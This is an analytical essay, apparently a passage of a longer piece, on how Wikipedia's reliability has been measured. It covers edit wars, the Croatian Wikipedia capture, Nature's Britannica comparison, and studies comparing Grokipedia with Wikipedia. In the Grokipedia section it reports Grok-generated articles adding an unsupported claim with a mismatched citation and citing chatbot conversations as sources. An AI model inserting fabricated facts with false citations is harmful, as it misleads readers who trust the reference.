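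Some of the flat stretches may not reflect consensus. The researchers read the talk pages and found that debates rarely ended on the merits. More often someone intervened from outside, one side got tired, or one group clearly outnumbered the other. The score can therefore level off even when the editor who gave up had the right date. The researchers also didn't find that talk pages calmed the edit wars. In English, more controversial articles tended to have longer talk pages (a correlation of 0.54), while Hungarian editors mostly reverted one another without discussion. In many articles, five pairs of editors accounted for more than half of the score.

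Reverts may not always indicate disagreement. The Oxford Internet Institute publicized research by some of its members that treated reverts between bots as fights. GroupLens' *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?* describes how Geiger and Halfaker repeated the work and objected that some routine jobs require bots to undo each other's edits. The score for edit wars also misses some corrections, because it detects a revert only when somebody restores an earlier version exactly. If an editor restores "1878" and fixes a comma in the same edit, the score doesn't count it as a revert.

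### Do politically mixed groups write better articles?

In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017) studied more than 230,000 English Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science. They found that articles tended to be better when editors on opposite sides kept fighting over them.

The researchers inferred each editor's politics from how much text the editor had added to articles about American conservatism and American liberalism. Scores ran from −1 (only articles about liberalism) to +1 (only articles about conservatism), with a correction that kept editors with only a few small edits near zero. The polarization of an article's team was the variance of its members' scores, which is high when the team has members near both ends of the scale. A program developed at Wikimedia graded the articles on a six-step scale from "stub" to "featured article".

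Articles by more polarized teams had higher grades, even after the researchers allowed for article length, the numbers of edits and editors, and the editors' experience. A one-unit increase in polarization multiplied the odds of a higher grade by almost 19 for political articles and by about 2 for articles on social issues and science.

The 19-fold increase in odds is less dramatic than it looks. Variance on this scale can't exceed 1, which a team reaches only if half its members are at each extreme. The variance across all editors of political articles was 0.04. If the regression used the same units, a difference of 0.04 between two teams would raise the odds of a better grade by about 12%, which is still a useful gain.

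Shi and colleagues think argument on talk pages explains the improvement. Polarized teams wrote more there, on a narrower range of subjects and in more varied language. They also cited Wikipedia's policies more often, especially neutral point of view and no original research. When the sides were balanced, their discussions contained less abuse, according to a program that detects harassment. In a survey, one editor recalled an intense conflict over a page related to homosexuality and conceded that the article was better for it. Editors who had fought alone against a like-minded group described disputes that were more bitter and often ended in bans.

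This fits poorly with what Yasseri and colleagues found on talk pages, but they looked at whether discussion ended edit wars, while Shi's group looked at the grade of the resulting articles. An argument can improve an article's sourcing even if neither side concedes.

It is uncertain whether mixed teams cause the better grades. Shi and colleagues point out that editors chose their own collaborators, and that people willing to work with opponents may simply be better editors. An important subject may also attract both camps and good sources, and controlling for the number of edits only partly accounts for this. A proper test would assign editors to teams at random. The researchers reply that Wikipedia has only one article per subject, so anyone who wants to influence that article has to work with whoever is already editing it. This reduces the concern about self-selection but doesn't remove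 it.

Both measurements also have problems. In a check with 28 American respondents, the measure of editors' politics had a correlation of only 0.35 with the party they reported. *Wikipedia and Westminster* (2020) found that editors of British politicians' pages also specialize by party, but a Labour voter might spend years removing flattery from Conservatives' pages and look like a Conservative by this method. The grading program used features of an article's content and didn't check facts. Its grades matched Wikipedia editors' grades exactly 63% of the time. The study is therefore decent evidence that mixed teams write fuller articles that look more like Wikipedia's best ones, but it didn't test whether those articles contain fewer false statements.

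### The capture of Croatian Wikipedia

From at least 2011 to 2020, a small group of administrators controlled Croatian Wikipedia and filled it with far-right history. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) gives the example of Jasenovac, a camp where Croatia's fascist Ustaše regime murdered prisoners during the Second World War. The English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp. Between 2017 and 2020, the Croatian article called it a "collection and labor camp" and gave Holocaust deniers' low estimates of the death toll the same weight as historians' figures.

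The administrators did this with Wikipedia's ordinary tools, reverting the edits of people who objected and blocking them. One editor told Kharazian and colleagues that an administrator had used a rule against hate speech to block another editor for pointing out the site's far-right bias. Members of the group coordinated on private chat channels and used extra accounts to swing votes. They also controlled the positions with access to the technical data that would have exposed those accounts. A steward, a volunteer with powers across Wikipedia's language editions, said that one of the group's appointees fabricated such data.

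A researcher with only the edit history might have thought the Jasenovac article was reliable. Unwelcome edits would have disappeared quickly, and a blocked editor can't revert anyone, so the controversy score could have stayed low. An accurate article that was well defended against vandalism would have the same figures. It took historians, journalists and comparisons with other language editions to show that the text was false.

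Kharazian and colleagues asked why the Serbian edition escaped capture even though it had nationalists too. They interviewed 15 people, including editors from both communities and volunteers who work across editions. Both editions had large audiences and were worth capturing, but one of Serbian Wikipedia's founders recalled offering administrator rights to anybody who stayed and edited for a month, which brought in people of different political views before any one group could take over. The Serbian edition also had written rules for removing administrators, and people who voted on them needed an account at least three months old. As late as June 2021, the Croatian page on administrators contained no procedure for removing one.

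This account is plausible, but comparing two editions can't show which of these differences mattered most, and the interviewees already knew the outcome. Size may also have mattered. Since 2016 the Serbian edition has averaged 318 active editors a month and the Croatian one 181. But some Croatian editors left because of the administrators, so the smaller number is partly a result of the capture.

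Outside help was slow to arrive. The first complaints came in about 2007 and press coverage in 2010, according to *Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021), a report for Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, The Signpost. The Record reports that other Croatian editors repeatedly tried and failed to regain control. Volunteers from across Wikipedia's editions banned the leading administrator in November 2020. An outside expert commissioned by the Wikimedia Foundation concluded that Wikipedia's global procedure for such complaints had plainly failed, and warned that the group might return under new names.

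For about a decade, anyone who copied Croatian Wikipedia for training got this material from a reference work that had Wikipedia's name and all its rules. Kharazian and colleagues mention similar complaints about the Azerbaijani edition, including its articles on the Armenian genocide. A developer who treats all editions of Wikipedia as equally reliable is trusting some communities that have far fewer people than the English one to resist a takeover.

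### Jimmy Wales and the article on Gaza

A few people had too much control over the text of Croatian Wikipedia. The most famous editor of English Wikipedia has little authority there, as a dispute in November 2025 showed.

Wikipedia's "Gaza genocide" article began in December 2023 under a title that referred to "allegations" of genocide, according to The Signpost. By late October 2025, its opening described the genocide, in Wikipedia's own voice, as the intentional and systematic destruction of the Palestinian people in Gaza by Israel. An editor protected the page on October 28 after repeated disputes, according to *Wikipedia co-founder joins editing conflict over the Gaza genocide page*. Five days later, Jimmy Wales posted a statement on the talk page. Al Jazeera's *Why did Wikipedia editor block edits to the ‘Gaza genocide’ page?* (2025) originally reported that Wales had locked the article,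 but was later corrected.

Semafor's *Wikipedia founder says ‘Gaza genocide’ page lacked neutrality* (2025) reports that Wales called the accusation of genocide "highly contested" and objected to the article stating it as fact. He suggested opening with the point that some governments, NGOs and legal bodies have made the charge and others have rejected it. Ynetnews' *Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales intervenes over ‘Gaza genocide’ page, citing anti-Israel bias* quotes his reminder that, under Wikipedia's policy, neutrality is "non-negotiable" and editors can't set it aside by consensus.

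One editor answered, "Show your homework and argue your position," and added that Wales "is just an editor. No offense." Wilmot (2026), in *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?*, reports that editors were angry partly because they had already spent an enormous amount of time weighing the evidence. Gizmodo described the article as deeply sourced. These editors can cite the neutrality policy too, under which articles should present views in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources. If most of the best sources conclude that Israel committed genocide, a sentence that only lists supporters and opponents could make the disagreement look more even than it is.

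The two sides therefore agreed on the rule but disagreed about what the sources support and which sources should count most. Wales is right that a majority of editors can't repeal neutrality, but somebody still has to decide what it requires in a given sentence. The editors deserve a serious answer because of their long work on the article, but they may still have got the balance wrong. Anyone can read both arguments on the talk page and judge them, which wasn't possible with the Croatian administrators' private chats.

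Wales's fame got him international news coverage within days, but it gave him no power to change the article. He had given up his special right to ban editors in 2022 and his administrator's powers in 2023, so he had to persuade other volunteers to change the wording, as anyone else would.

In June 2026 the Israeli news site ynet reported that Wikipedia had permanently blocked its other cofounder, Larry Sanger, who had sought to bring in pro-Israel editors. Another Israeli site, Kikar HaShabbat, attributed the block to his demands for neutrality in articles on Israel and Gaza.

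Banning a Wikipedia editor stops the account from adding anything new, but the editor's old sentences stay in the articles, and in any copies made of them, until somebody goes back to check. The Anti-Defamation League's *Damage Done* (2026) criticizes Wikipedia for leaving banned editors' work unreviewed. The ADL campaigns against antisemitism and has a stake in these disputes, so others may disagree about which edits were biased, but the problem it describes follows from how bans work, whichever side the editor was on.

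## Expert comparisons of Wikipedia with Britannica

An outside expert can find errors in an article that its edit history doesn't reveal. Since 2005, journalists and researchers have recruited experts to look for such errors, usually comparing Wikipedia with Britannica or a textbook.

### The Nature investigation

In December 2005 the journal Nature published *Internet encyclopaedias go head to head*, an investigation by the reporter Jim Giles and colleagues on its news staff. They chose 50 scientific subjects, took the articles on each from the Wikipedia and Britannica websites, and sent each pair to an expert on the subject without saying which encyclopedia each article came from. They received 42 usable reviews.

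The reviewers looked for factual errors, critical omissions and misleading statements. The news staff then read the reviews and counted the problems. The Signpost's *Nature study measures Wikipedia against Britannica* adds the article-by-article results, which a Nature employee had posted on a blog.

| | Wikipedia | Britannica |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, omissions and misleading statements | 162 | 123 |
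| Average per article | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Serious errors, such as misunderstanding an important concept | 4 | 4 |
| Pairs in which it had fewer problems (10 were draws) | 10 | 22 |
| Articles with no problems at all | 4 | 2 |

Wikipedia had 32% more problems than Britannica, but the number of serious ones was no higher. Britannica did better in 22 of the 32 pairs that had a winner. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in 20. Britannica's lead was probably real, but 42 pairs are too few to establish how large it was. A historian who had written a book about the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev found 19 errors in Wikipedia's article on him and 8 in Britannica's. Without that pair, the averages would be 3.5 errors per article for Wikipedia and 2.8 for Britannica, and the gap in total errors would shrink by more than a quarter.

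These averages are per article, so they match a per-word comparison only if the articles are the same length. Suppose Wikipedia's article on a subject has 4 errors in 2,000 words and Britannica's has 3 in 1,000. Wikipedia's article has more errors, but Britannica's has a higher error rate, with 3 per thousand words against 2. A reader looking up one subject may care about the article as a whole, while a developer training a model on every sentence has more reason to care about the rate per word.

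Nature's staff tried to choose articles of similar length, and sometimes trimmed them. Wikipedia editors' first reconstruction of the lengths suggested that Wikipedia had fewer errors for its size, but that reconstruction had left out some of Britannica's text. One of the editors, Steven G. Johnson, told The Signpost that some of the apparent differences in length still "mystified" him. Even with correct lengths, dividing the error totals (162 for Wikipedia and 123 for Britannica) by the number of words would be a mistake, because the totals include omissions, which should be fewer in a longer article even though it has more room for false statements.

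### Britannica's rebuttal

In March 2006, Encyclopædia Britannica demanded that Nature fully retract its investigation. The company's *Fatally Flawed* (2006) called the investigation "completely without merit" and disputed dozens of the reported errors one by one. Nature (2006) refused the next day and later answered the main complaints point by point.

Much of the dispute was about which text the reviewers had received. Britannica objected that some of it came from its yearbooks or its encyclopedia for students. The reviewer of "lipid" got a 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article, then complained that it didn't mention saturated fats. For the aldol reaction, a way of joining molecules, Nature's staff had combined passages from two articles and written a phrase to link them.

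Nature replied that it had meant to compare websites, and that a search on Britannica's site returned yearbook and student articles alongside the main encyclopedia. It said it had used introductions when an encyclopedia split a subject among several entries, and hadn't counted omissions that a summary couldn't be expected to cover. It had combined entries to avoid accusing Britannica of omitting something that appeared in another entry. Nature conceded that the aldol text may have confused its reviewer, but said that two of the four errors found there were plain errors of fact.

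The defense of using the yearbooks is reasonable, since people who search a website get whatever it returns. The excerpts are a bigger problem, because even a fair reviewer who sees only a small part of an article will report omissions that the rest may fill. Nature also cut some Wikipedia articles, but neither side worked out how many of the counted omissions came from the cuts, so nobody can correct the totals for them.

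Britannica also objected that Nature hadn't checked what its reviewers said. For example, one reviewer said an Italian town was called Crotona, but the US Board on Geographic Names spells it Crotone, as Britannica had. Other supposed errors were editorial choices. A reviewer wanted a chemical equation in the article on the Haber-Bosch process for making ammonia, but Britannica thought a description in words was enough for general readers.

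Nature admitted that it hadn't checked the reviewers' claims. It argued that because the reviewers didn't know which encyclopedia they were reading, their mistakes should have affected both equally. It also pointed out that Britannica had disputed fewer than half of the 123 problems.

If Britannica was right about every problem it disputed, at least 62 would remain (about 1.5 per article), far fewer than Wikipedia's 162. But nobody had challenged Wikipedia's list with the same determination. If half of Wikipedia's problems were also spurious, 81 would remain, and the ratio would be about the same as before. Britannica's objections are a good reason to distrust the average of three errors per article, but a much weaker reason to distrust the comparison with Wikipedia.

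One of Britannica's objections would have helped Wikipedia. Britannica's article called Mendeleev the 17th child in his family, but the reviewer said he was the 13th surviving child of 17. Britannica replied that scholars disagree about whether he was the 13th or the 14th. Nature had given "14th" as an example of a mistake, and since Britannica had said 17th, that mistake must have been Wikipedia's. If scholars do disagree, 14th is a defensible answer, but 17th is still an error.

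Nature's argument from blind review works for honest mistakes by the reviewers, but it doesn't cover the news staff, who chose the extracts, presumably knew where they came from, and decided which comments to count. Several people also told The Signpost that a reader could probably have guessed an extract's source from the writing.

Two of Britannica's other complaints don't affect the result. Britannica objected that "comes close" was misleading because Wikipedia had a third more inaccuracies. Nature thought the phrase fairly described four errors against three, and had printed both totals. Britannica also accused Nature of treating all errors alike, but the original article had reported the eight serious ones separately.

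Britannica had a better case when it asked for the reviewers' full reports. Nature had published a list of the errors it counted, but withheld the reports because the reviewers had written them in confidence and almost all wanted to stay anonymous. That was a fair reason, but it left outsiders unable to check which criticisms Nature's staff had rejected, or whether the staff had been equally strict with both encyclopedias.

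Both encyclopedias used the reviews to fix their articles. Wikipedia volunteers started a correction project on December 22, 2005, the day Nature released its list, and reported 34 days later that they had fixed everything on it, according to The Signpost's *Britannica responds to Nature*. Britannica said it had corrected the errors it accepted, and its spokesman said the company had already known about some of them. Both could repair errors once an expert had listed them, but these corrections are little evidence of how long errors last when nobody has listed them.

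The count of "four errors against three" is too old to describe either encyclopedia today. Editors have had two decades to revise both works, and *Wikipedia: Why is the common knowledge resource still neglected by academics?* reports that the number of Wikipedia articles had grown sixfold by 2019.

### Later comparisons in history and medicine

Wikipedia did much worse in a comparison of history articles. *Comparison of Wikipedia and other encyclopedias for accuracy, breadth, and depth* (Holman Rector, 2008) checked nine Wikipedia articles against Britannica and two specialist reference works on American history and biography. Wikipedia's accuracy was 80%, and the other works scored 95% to 96%. Eight of the nine Wikipedia articles contained inaccuracies, and at least two had major flaws. Wikipedia was wrong at least four times as often as the other works, a far bigger gap than Nature found.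 But the sample was only nine articles, and Holman Rector chose some of them deliberately instead of at random.

How a historian defines quality can also change the result. *Accuracy and quality in historical representation* (Halsted, 2013) compared Wikipedia with textbooks and current scholarship on the Investiture Controversy, a medieval struggle between popes and kings over the appointment of bishops. Wikipedia did better on the quality of the whole account than on dates and events alone. A model trained on the article would learn the dates as well as the interpretation, so the narrower test still matters.

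In *Quality of information sources about mental disorders*, Reavley, Mackinnon and colleagues compared text on ten mental health topics, taken in 2010 from Wikipedia, 13 other websites, Britannica and a psychiatry textbook. They removed anything that identified the source and put the texts in random order. Three psychologists rated the depression topics and three others rated the schizophrenia topics, using five-point scales for accuracy, up-to-dateness, breadth, referencing and readability. Across all the topics, Wikipedia had the highest ratings for everything except readability.

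The study was carefully designed, but it was a poor comparison of Wikipedia with Britannica. The researchers deliberately picked narrow, controversial and fast-changing topics, such as fish oils for depression, and by their word counts Britannica had no text on five of the ten. The results are decent evidence that Wikipedia covered these topics well and that a general encyclopedia with a small staff often didn't cover them. They can't establish which encyclopedia makes fewer mistakes when both have an article.

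The highest score for accuracy came from pharmacology. Kräenbring, Monzon Penza and colleagues (2014), in *Accuracy and Completeness of Drug Information in Wikipedia*, picked 100 drugs at random from a list of 300 that medical students in Munich have to learn. For each drug, they extracted the statements shared by two standard German textbooks, then looked for them in German Wikipedia, which was 99.7% accurate and 83.8% complete. On a set of 50 drugs, English Wikipedia was about as accurate and 93.1% complete.

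The paper reports 99.7% accuracy for Wikipedia, defining accuracy as the number of correct statements in Wikipedia divided by the number of statements that the two textbooks share. But Wikipedia lacked 16.2% of those shared statements, so by that definition it couldn't have scored above 83.8%. The 99.7% must cover only the statements that Wikipedia did include. It also leaves out any claim in Wikipedia that doesn't appear in both textbooks, which is where an unusual mistake is most likely to be.

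McGill University's *Can You Trust Dr. Wikipedia?* describes a less favorable study of drug articles from 2023, which rated nearly two-thirds of the articles on 100 randomly chosen chemotherapy drugs as poor because they lacked basic facts such as how patients take the drug. The results differ partly because this study measured completeness, and an article can omit a great deal without stating anything false. The choice of drugs also differed. Every medical student in Munich studies the drugs on the earlier list, while a specialized cancer drug probably has fewer people maintaining its article.

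Wikipedia's own foundation also commissioned a comparison, covering more than one language, from Oxford University and the e-learning company Epic (Price, 2011, *New comparative study to re-examine the quality and accuracy of Wikipedia*). The finished pilot had only 22 articles, partly because the researchers struggled to find other encyclopedias with articles substantial enough to compare. Wikipedia did well, but the researchers warned against generalizing.

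These results can't be averaged into one score for Wikipedia because the studies used different methods and covered different subjects in different years. Nature counted problems per article, Reavley and colleagues collected ratings, and Kräenbring and colleagues looked up statements from textbooks. The studies do agree that accuracy and completeness are separate achievements, and the medical ones mostly found Wikipedia more accurate than complete.

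### Political slant

Experts can often settle a date or a drug's side effects, but they may disagree as much as everyone else on contested political questions. Greenstein and Zhu (2018), in *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?*, avoided this problem by measuring language instead of accuracy. They matched 3,918 Wikipedia articles on US politics with Britannica articles on the same subjects, all from June 8, 2012. Software then searched for 1,000 phrases that earlier research had associated with one party or the other, such as "death tax", a Republican name for the estate tax.

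Each article got a slant score, negative if its phrases leaned Democratic and positive if they leaned Republican. Its bias was the same number without the sign. Opposite slants cancel out when averaged, so two articles scoring −0.3 and +0.3 have an average slant of zero but an average bias of 0.3.

| Average | Wikipedia | Britannica |
|---|---|---|
| Slant | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| Bias | 0.14 | 0.07 |
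| Words per article | 4,113 | 1,778 |
| Articles with at least one of the phrases | 73% | 34% |

Wikipedia and Britannica both leaned slightly Democratic. Wikipedia leaned further and was twice as biased as Britannica. The difference in slant was not statistically significant in 19 of 23 subject areas. On immigration, Wikipedia leaned more Republican than Britannica.

Length explains much of the difference. A short article is more likely to contain none of the phrases, and so to show no slant. When Greenstein and Zhu allowed for length, the gap in bias fell from 0.074 to 0.023. When they divided each article's bias by its number of words, Wikipedia came out less biased than Britannica. That reversal is weak evidence, because a single loaded phrase gives a very short article a very high score per word, and one of the Britannica articles had only seven words. Greenstein and Zhu call the difference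 barely meaningful.

They also found that Wikipedia articles with more revisions were less biased. Doubling the number of revisions was associated with a drop in bias of about 0.01, while doubling the length was associated with a rise of about 0.02. The most heavily revised articles were about as neutral as Britannica's, but most articles are never revised that much. The average article already had 1,924 revisions, and closing the gap of 0.023 that remained after allowing for length would take roughly five times as many.

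This fits what Shi and colleagues found about politically mixed teams of editors, and it has the same weakness, since important subjects attract both editors and good sources. Greenstein and Zhu compared different articles on one day rather than following the same articles through revisions. Counting phrases also can't detect a false statement in neutral language, and it treats an article that quotes a senator attacking the "death tax" the same as one that adopts the term.

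### What a fair comparison needs

The dispute over the Nature investigation and the later studies point to five requirements for a fair comparison. Researchers should choose topics at random, hide the source from the reviewers, define the categories of error beforehand, account for article length, and publish the reviews. None of the accuracy comparisons met all five.

| Study | Choice of topics | Blind review | Categories fixed | Length | Reviews published |
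|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nature | By hand, for variety | Yes | Yes, but staff chose which comments to count | Some trimming | List of errors only |
| Reavley and colleagues | By hand | Yes | Yes | No adjustment | Average ratings only |
| Kräenbring and colleagues | Random, from a list | None described | Yes | Scored by share of statements | Supplementary data |
| Greenstein and Zhu | Every match they found | Scored by software | Yes | Yes | No reviewers |

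Greenstein and Zhu come closest to meeting the requirements, but they didn't measure accuracy. Blind review is the easiest requirement to drop, because disguising a web page takes work. In *Wikipedia in Vascular Surgery Medical Education* (Yacob, Lotfi and colleagues, 2020), for example, two medical learners judged eight topics on the original platforms, so they knew whether they were reading Wikipedia or a surgery textbook. A reviewer who already distrusts Wikipedia may look harder for its mistakes.

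Nature could easily have avoided some of its difficulties. Its staff could have asked reviewers at the start for permission to publish their reports anonymously. They could also have sent reviewers whole articles, counted false statements separately from omissions, and reported the number of false statements both per article and per thousand words. A second expert on each subject would have caught some errors like the one about Crotone. Auditors who check articles claim by claim can partly avoid the problem with length by reporting the share of claims that are true.

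Even a perfect comparison with Britannica would leave most of Wikipedia untested, because it can only cover subjects that have an article in both encyclopedias. Greenstein and Zhu started with 70,668 Wikipedia articles on US politics and found a Britannica match for about one in 18. Britannica tends to cover important subjects, and Wikipedia's articles on those subjects have the most readers and editors. An article on a minor subject such as the Harrow Bridge would never be in the sample, but a developer who copies all of Wikipedia would still include it.

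## Large-scale comparisons of Grokipedia with Wikipedia

Nature's comparison of Wikipedia with Britannica needed a separate expert for each pair of articles, and ended up with 42 pairs. Software can compare hundreds of thousands of pairs, including articles on minor subjects that Britannica never covered. Since Grokipedia's launch, several research groups have measured how much text it shares with Wikipedia, which websites each one cites, and which way their political articles lean. These measurements help show where the text came from, but they can't establish whether a particular claim is true.

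### How a program compares two encyclopedias

Researchers first pair Grokipedia's articles with Wikipedia's. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all of Grokipedia's entries at launch had the same title as a Wikipedia page. Matching by title still loses some subjects. In *Directional Semantic Drift Across Grokipedia Versions*, Batzdorfer and Tölkes (2026) looked for the 1,000 largest cities in each of two countries, the United States and Germany, and found all of them on Wikipedia. They could pair only 1,387 of the 2,000, because Grokipedia named its articles less consistently and lacked many of the smaller German towns.

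The next step is to measure how similar the paired texts are. A program called an embedding model turns each passage into a long list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. If the lists for two passages are **a** and **b**, their cosine similarity is

similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| × |**b**|)

Identical passages score 1, and less related passages score lower. The score isn't the percentage of copied text, since two independently written articles about the Harrow Bridge would both mention girders, a river and a county, and so would score well above zero. Scores also depend on the model and on how researchers divide the text. Batzdorfer and Tölkes got an average of 0.943 for their cities, but their figure can't be compared with other researchers' because they used a different model and averaged each article's sentences together.

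*How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025) combined eight measures of vocabulary, short phrases, meaning and style to compare 17,790 pairs of articles. Average similarity was 0.86 for meaning but only 0.37 for shared three-word sequences, so two articles can say much the same thing with few phrases in common.

None of these measures reliably catches small factual changes. If Grok copied Wikipedia's article on the Harrow Bridge but changed 1878 to 1887, the scores would barely change. PolitiFact found that Grokipedia's article on the singer Feist copied Wikipedia's but added that her father died in May 2021. The footnote cited a 2017 ranking of Canadian indie rock songs, which couldn't have reported a death in 2021.

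To compare sources, a program usually takes the website's name from each footnote and looks it up in a table of ratings. This is fast enough for millions of footnotes. But a rating for a whole website doesn't show what is on the linked page, or whether the page supports the sentence that cites it.

### How much text came from Wikipedia

*What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compared Wikipedia with 883,858 Grokipedia articles, 99.8% of the total, downloaded in the last days of October 2025. Grokipedia had only about 12% as many articles as English Wikipedia, but the corresponding Wikipedia pages received about 69% of that site's views for the month. Triedman disclosed working part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, which sells access to Wikipedia's content, and described the research as independent of Wikimedia. The data and code are public.

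Fifty-six percent of the Grokipedia articles carried a notice that their content was "adapted from Wikipedia" under a license that allows copying with credit. Articles with the notice had an average similarity to Wikipedia of 0.90, compared with 0.77 for those without it.

Some copied articles lack the notice. Grokipedia's article on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in India had none, but it matched Wikipedia's wording, including the ungrammatical phrase "Commissioned on 1996". A shared source could explain matching facts, but two writers are very unlikely to make the same grammatical error unless one copied the other.

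Grok was most likely to rewrite the articles that Wikipedia's volunteers had worked on hardest. Hadad and colleagues found that the number of references in a Wikipedia article was the best predictor of rewriting, and that articles with recent reverts were also more likely to be rewritten. They counted every article without the notice as rewritten, so they misclassified a few unmarked copies like the one on the power station. In a random sample of 30,000 articles, Triedman and Mantzarlis similarly found that those Wikimedia's software graded highest were the least likely to carry the notice. Of 2,056 articles on subjects that Wikipedia's editors list as controversial, 93% lacked the notice, compared with 44% of all articles.

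*Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles* (Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026), the final version of the Dublin study, compared articles drawn from Wikipedia's most-edited pages. As expected for such pages, most of the Grokipedia versions were rewrites. The study classed 66% of the pairs as clearly different and 34% as highly similar. Among the clearly different pairs, Grokipedia's articles averaged 8,983 words to Wikipedia's 6,915, and a standard readability formula put them six school grades higher. They had 21 references per thousand words, compared with 35 on Wikipedia. The gap was almost as large among the highly similar pairs (21 against 34), which suggests that Grokipedia often kept Wikipedia's wording but not all of its footnotes.

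Grokipedia's rewriting usually kept Wikipedia's narrative. Hadad and colleagues used software to extract who did what to whom from popular pages on US politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories. For example, the software recorded a supportive link from Senator Mark Kelly to Donald Trump based on a sentence in which Kelly credits Trump with a peace deal. More than three-quarters of the people and organizations they compared had nearly the same balance of supportive and hostile links in both encyclopedias.

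Most of these figures describe Grokipedia's first version, which xAI updated on November 21, 2025. Of the city articles that Batzdorfer and Tölkes followed, 174 had the Wikipedia notice before the update and none had it afterward. The articles that lost the notice also moved further from Wikipedia than the others did, so the researchers think Grok rewrote them. Lawfare reports another mass rewrite on March 14, 2026. If the notice has disappeared everywhere, nobody can repeat the 56% count on the current text, and a developer who downloads it now has no label showing which articles began as copies.

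### Which sources the articles cite

Triedman and Mantzarlis looked up the cited websites in Wikipedia's perennial sources list, where the software blocks links to "blacklisted" sites.

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing at least one "blacklisted" source | 0.6% | 5.5% |
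| The same, for articles without the notice on Grokipedia | 0.9% | 11.7% |

Grokipedia's longer articles partly explain the ninefold difference in blacklisted sources. Across the whole site, they had almost twice as many citations as the matching Wikipedia articles, and so more chances to include a bad one. As a share of all citations, blacklisted sources were a little under four times as common on Grokipedia, which is still a large difference, though such citations were only about one in a thousand.

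A more serious objection is that Wikipedia's editors wrote the list. Elon Musk calls Wikipedia an "extension of legacy media propaganda", and someone who agrees won't accept its editors' opinion of the media as a fair test. The test also favors Wikipedia because Wikipedia blocks certain links and so contains few of them.

Triedman and Mantzarlis therefore repeated the comparison with scores from outside Wikipedia. Hause Lin and colleagues had combined several sets of expert ratings of news sites into a single score from 0 to 1. Sites scoring at least 0.6 received 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's. That relative drop of 22% is smaller than the 39% drop for sources rated "generally reliable" on Wikipedia's own list. Sites scoring below 0.2 received three times as large a share of citations on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia.

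Musk's supporters could argue that professional raters share the politics of Wikipedia's editors. Shared politics may explain some disagreements about partisan newspapers, but it is a poor defense of Grokipedia's 42 citations to Stormfront, a neo-Nazi forum. The ratings have a bigger weakness: neither set covers most of the websites that either encyclopedia cites.

Counting cited websites can make the wrong encyclopedia look more scholarly. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 19 academic websites among the 100 that Grokipedia cited most, and two among Wikipedia's top 100. Mehdizadeh and colleagues later had a language model classify almost 600,000 citations from 1,000 heavily edited pairs of articles by the work cited instead of the website. They found that academic works made up about 27% of Wikipedia's citations, 2.7 times Grokipedia's share.

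Books explain part of the reversal. About 10% of Wikipedia's citations in the sample link to books on Google Books or the Internet Archive, and counting websites leaves these out of the scholarly total. Many other citations name a book without a link. The two studies also used different articles and were ten months apart. Grokipedia probably didn't become much less academic in that time, since its academic share rose slightly, from 9.9% to 10.4%, in 69 articles that Mehdizadeh and colleagues captured near both dates.

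In a test of the newer method, a second model agreed with the first on 82% of the sample. Where the models disagreed, two human coders agreed with each other only 30% of the time. Many of the hard cases involved telling news from opinion, so the finding about academic sources is more reliable than any small difference between news and opinion.

Grokipedia also cites Grok. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 citations to conversations with the chatbot that users had shared on X. A sentence about the former Belgian prime minister Guy Verhofstadt cites a conversation that begins with a user asking Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him. Grok ended its answer by calling some of the dirt solid and some speculative. By September 2026, Grokipedia also linked to itself, with 269 such links across 29 of the 1,000 articles that Mehdizadeh and colleagues examined. Wikipedia bans citing itself to prevent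 this kind of circular support.

### Whether Grokipedia leans right

Researchers have measured political slant by which news outlets articles cite, how favorably they portray politicians, and how partisan their sentences sound. The results differ enough that "Grokipedia leans right" is only a rough summary.

Mohammadi and Yasseri scored each article by the average political leaning of the news outlets it cited, then subtracted Wikipedia's average from Grokipedia's. Articles that Grok had left mostly unchanged showed little difference. The rewritten ones shifted to the right on average, most strongly on religion, history, and literature and art, although many individual articles shifted left. Both encyclopedias still cited mostly left-leaning outlets. In the earlier version of the study, the rewritten articles' average was 31% of the way to the left end of the scale on Wikipedia and 25% on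 Grokipedia. The method doesn't account for why an article cites an outlet, so citing a conservative newspaper to contradict it still counts as a move to the right.

In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) had four language models (Claude, Grok, Mistral and DeepSeek) rate the text of both encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 people who had served in governments around the world. Each model rated every article on a five-point scale from strongly biased against the politician to strongly biased in favor. The researchers then compared the ratings with experts' scores for the politicians' parties on nine subjects, such as economic policy, immigration and gay rights.

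The models rated Grokipedia's articles as biased 39% of the time and Wikipedia's 29.7% of the time. In both, the bias was more often favorable than hostile. Grokipedia's articles were more favorable to politicians from economically right-wing parties and less favorable to those from parties that support gay rights. Wikipedia's articles were slightly more favorable to politicians from parties that support gay rights or immigration. Party ideology explained 22% of the variation in the ratings of Grokipedia's articles and 6% for Wikipedia's.

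The two headline percentages depend heavily on Claude, which rated only a quarter of the articles neutral, while DeepSeek rated 87% neutral. Without Claude, the shares rated biased would be about 24% for Grokipedia and 18% for Wikipedia. All four models rated Grokipedia as more biased, though Grok's gap was the smallest. The instructions used Wikipedia's definition of neutrality, which might have skewed the results. When the researchers removed that definition and repeated the test on 100 pairs, 86% of the ratings stayed exactly the same. They didn't compare the ratings with human judgments, so they could have missed a bias that all four models share.

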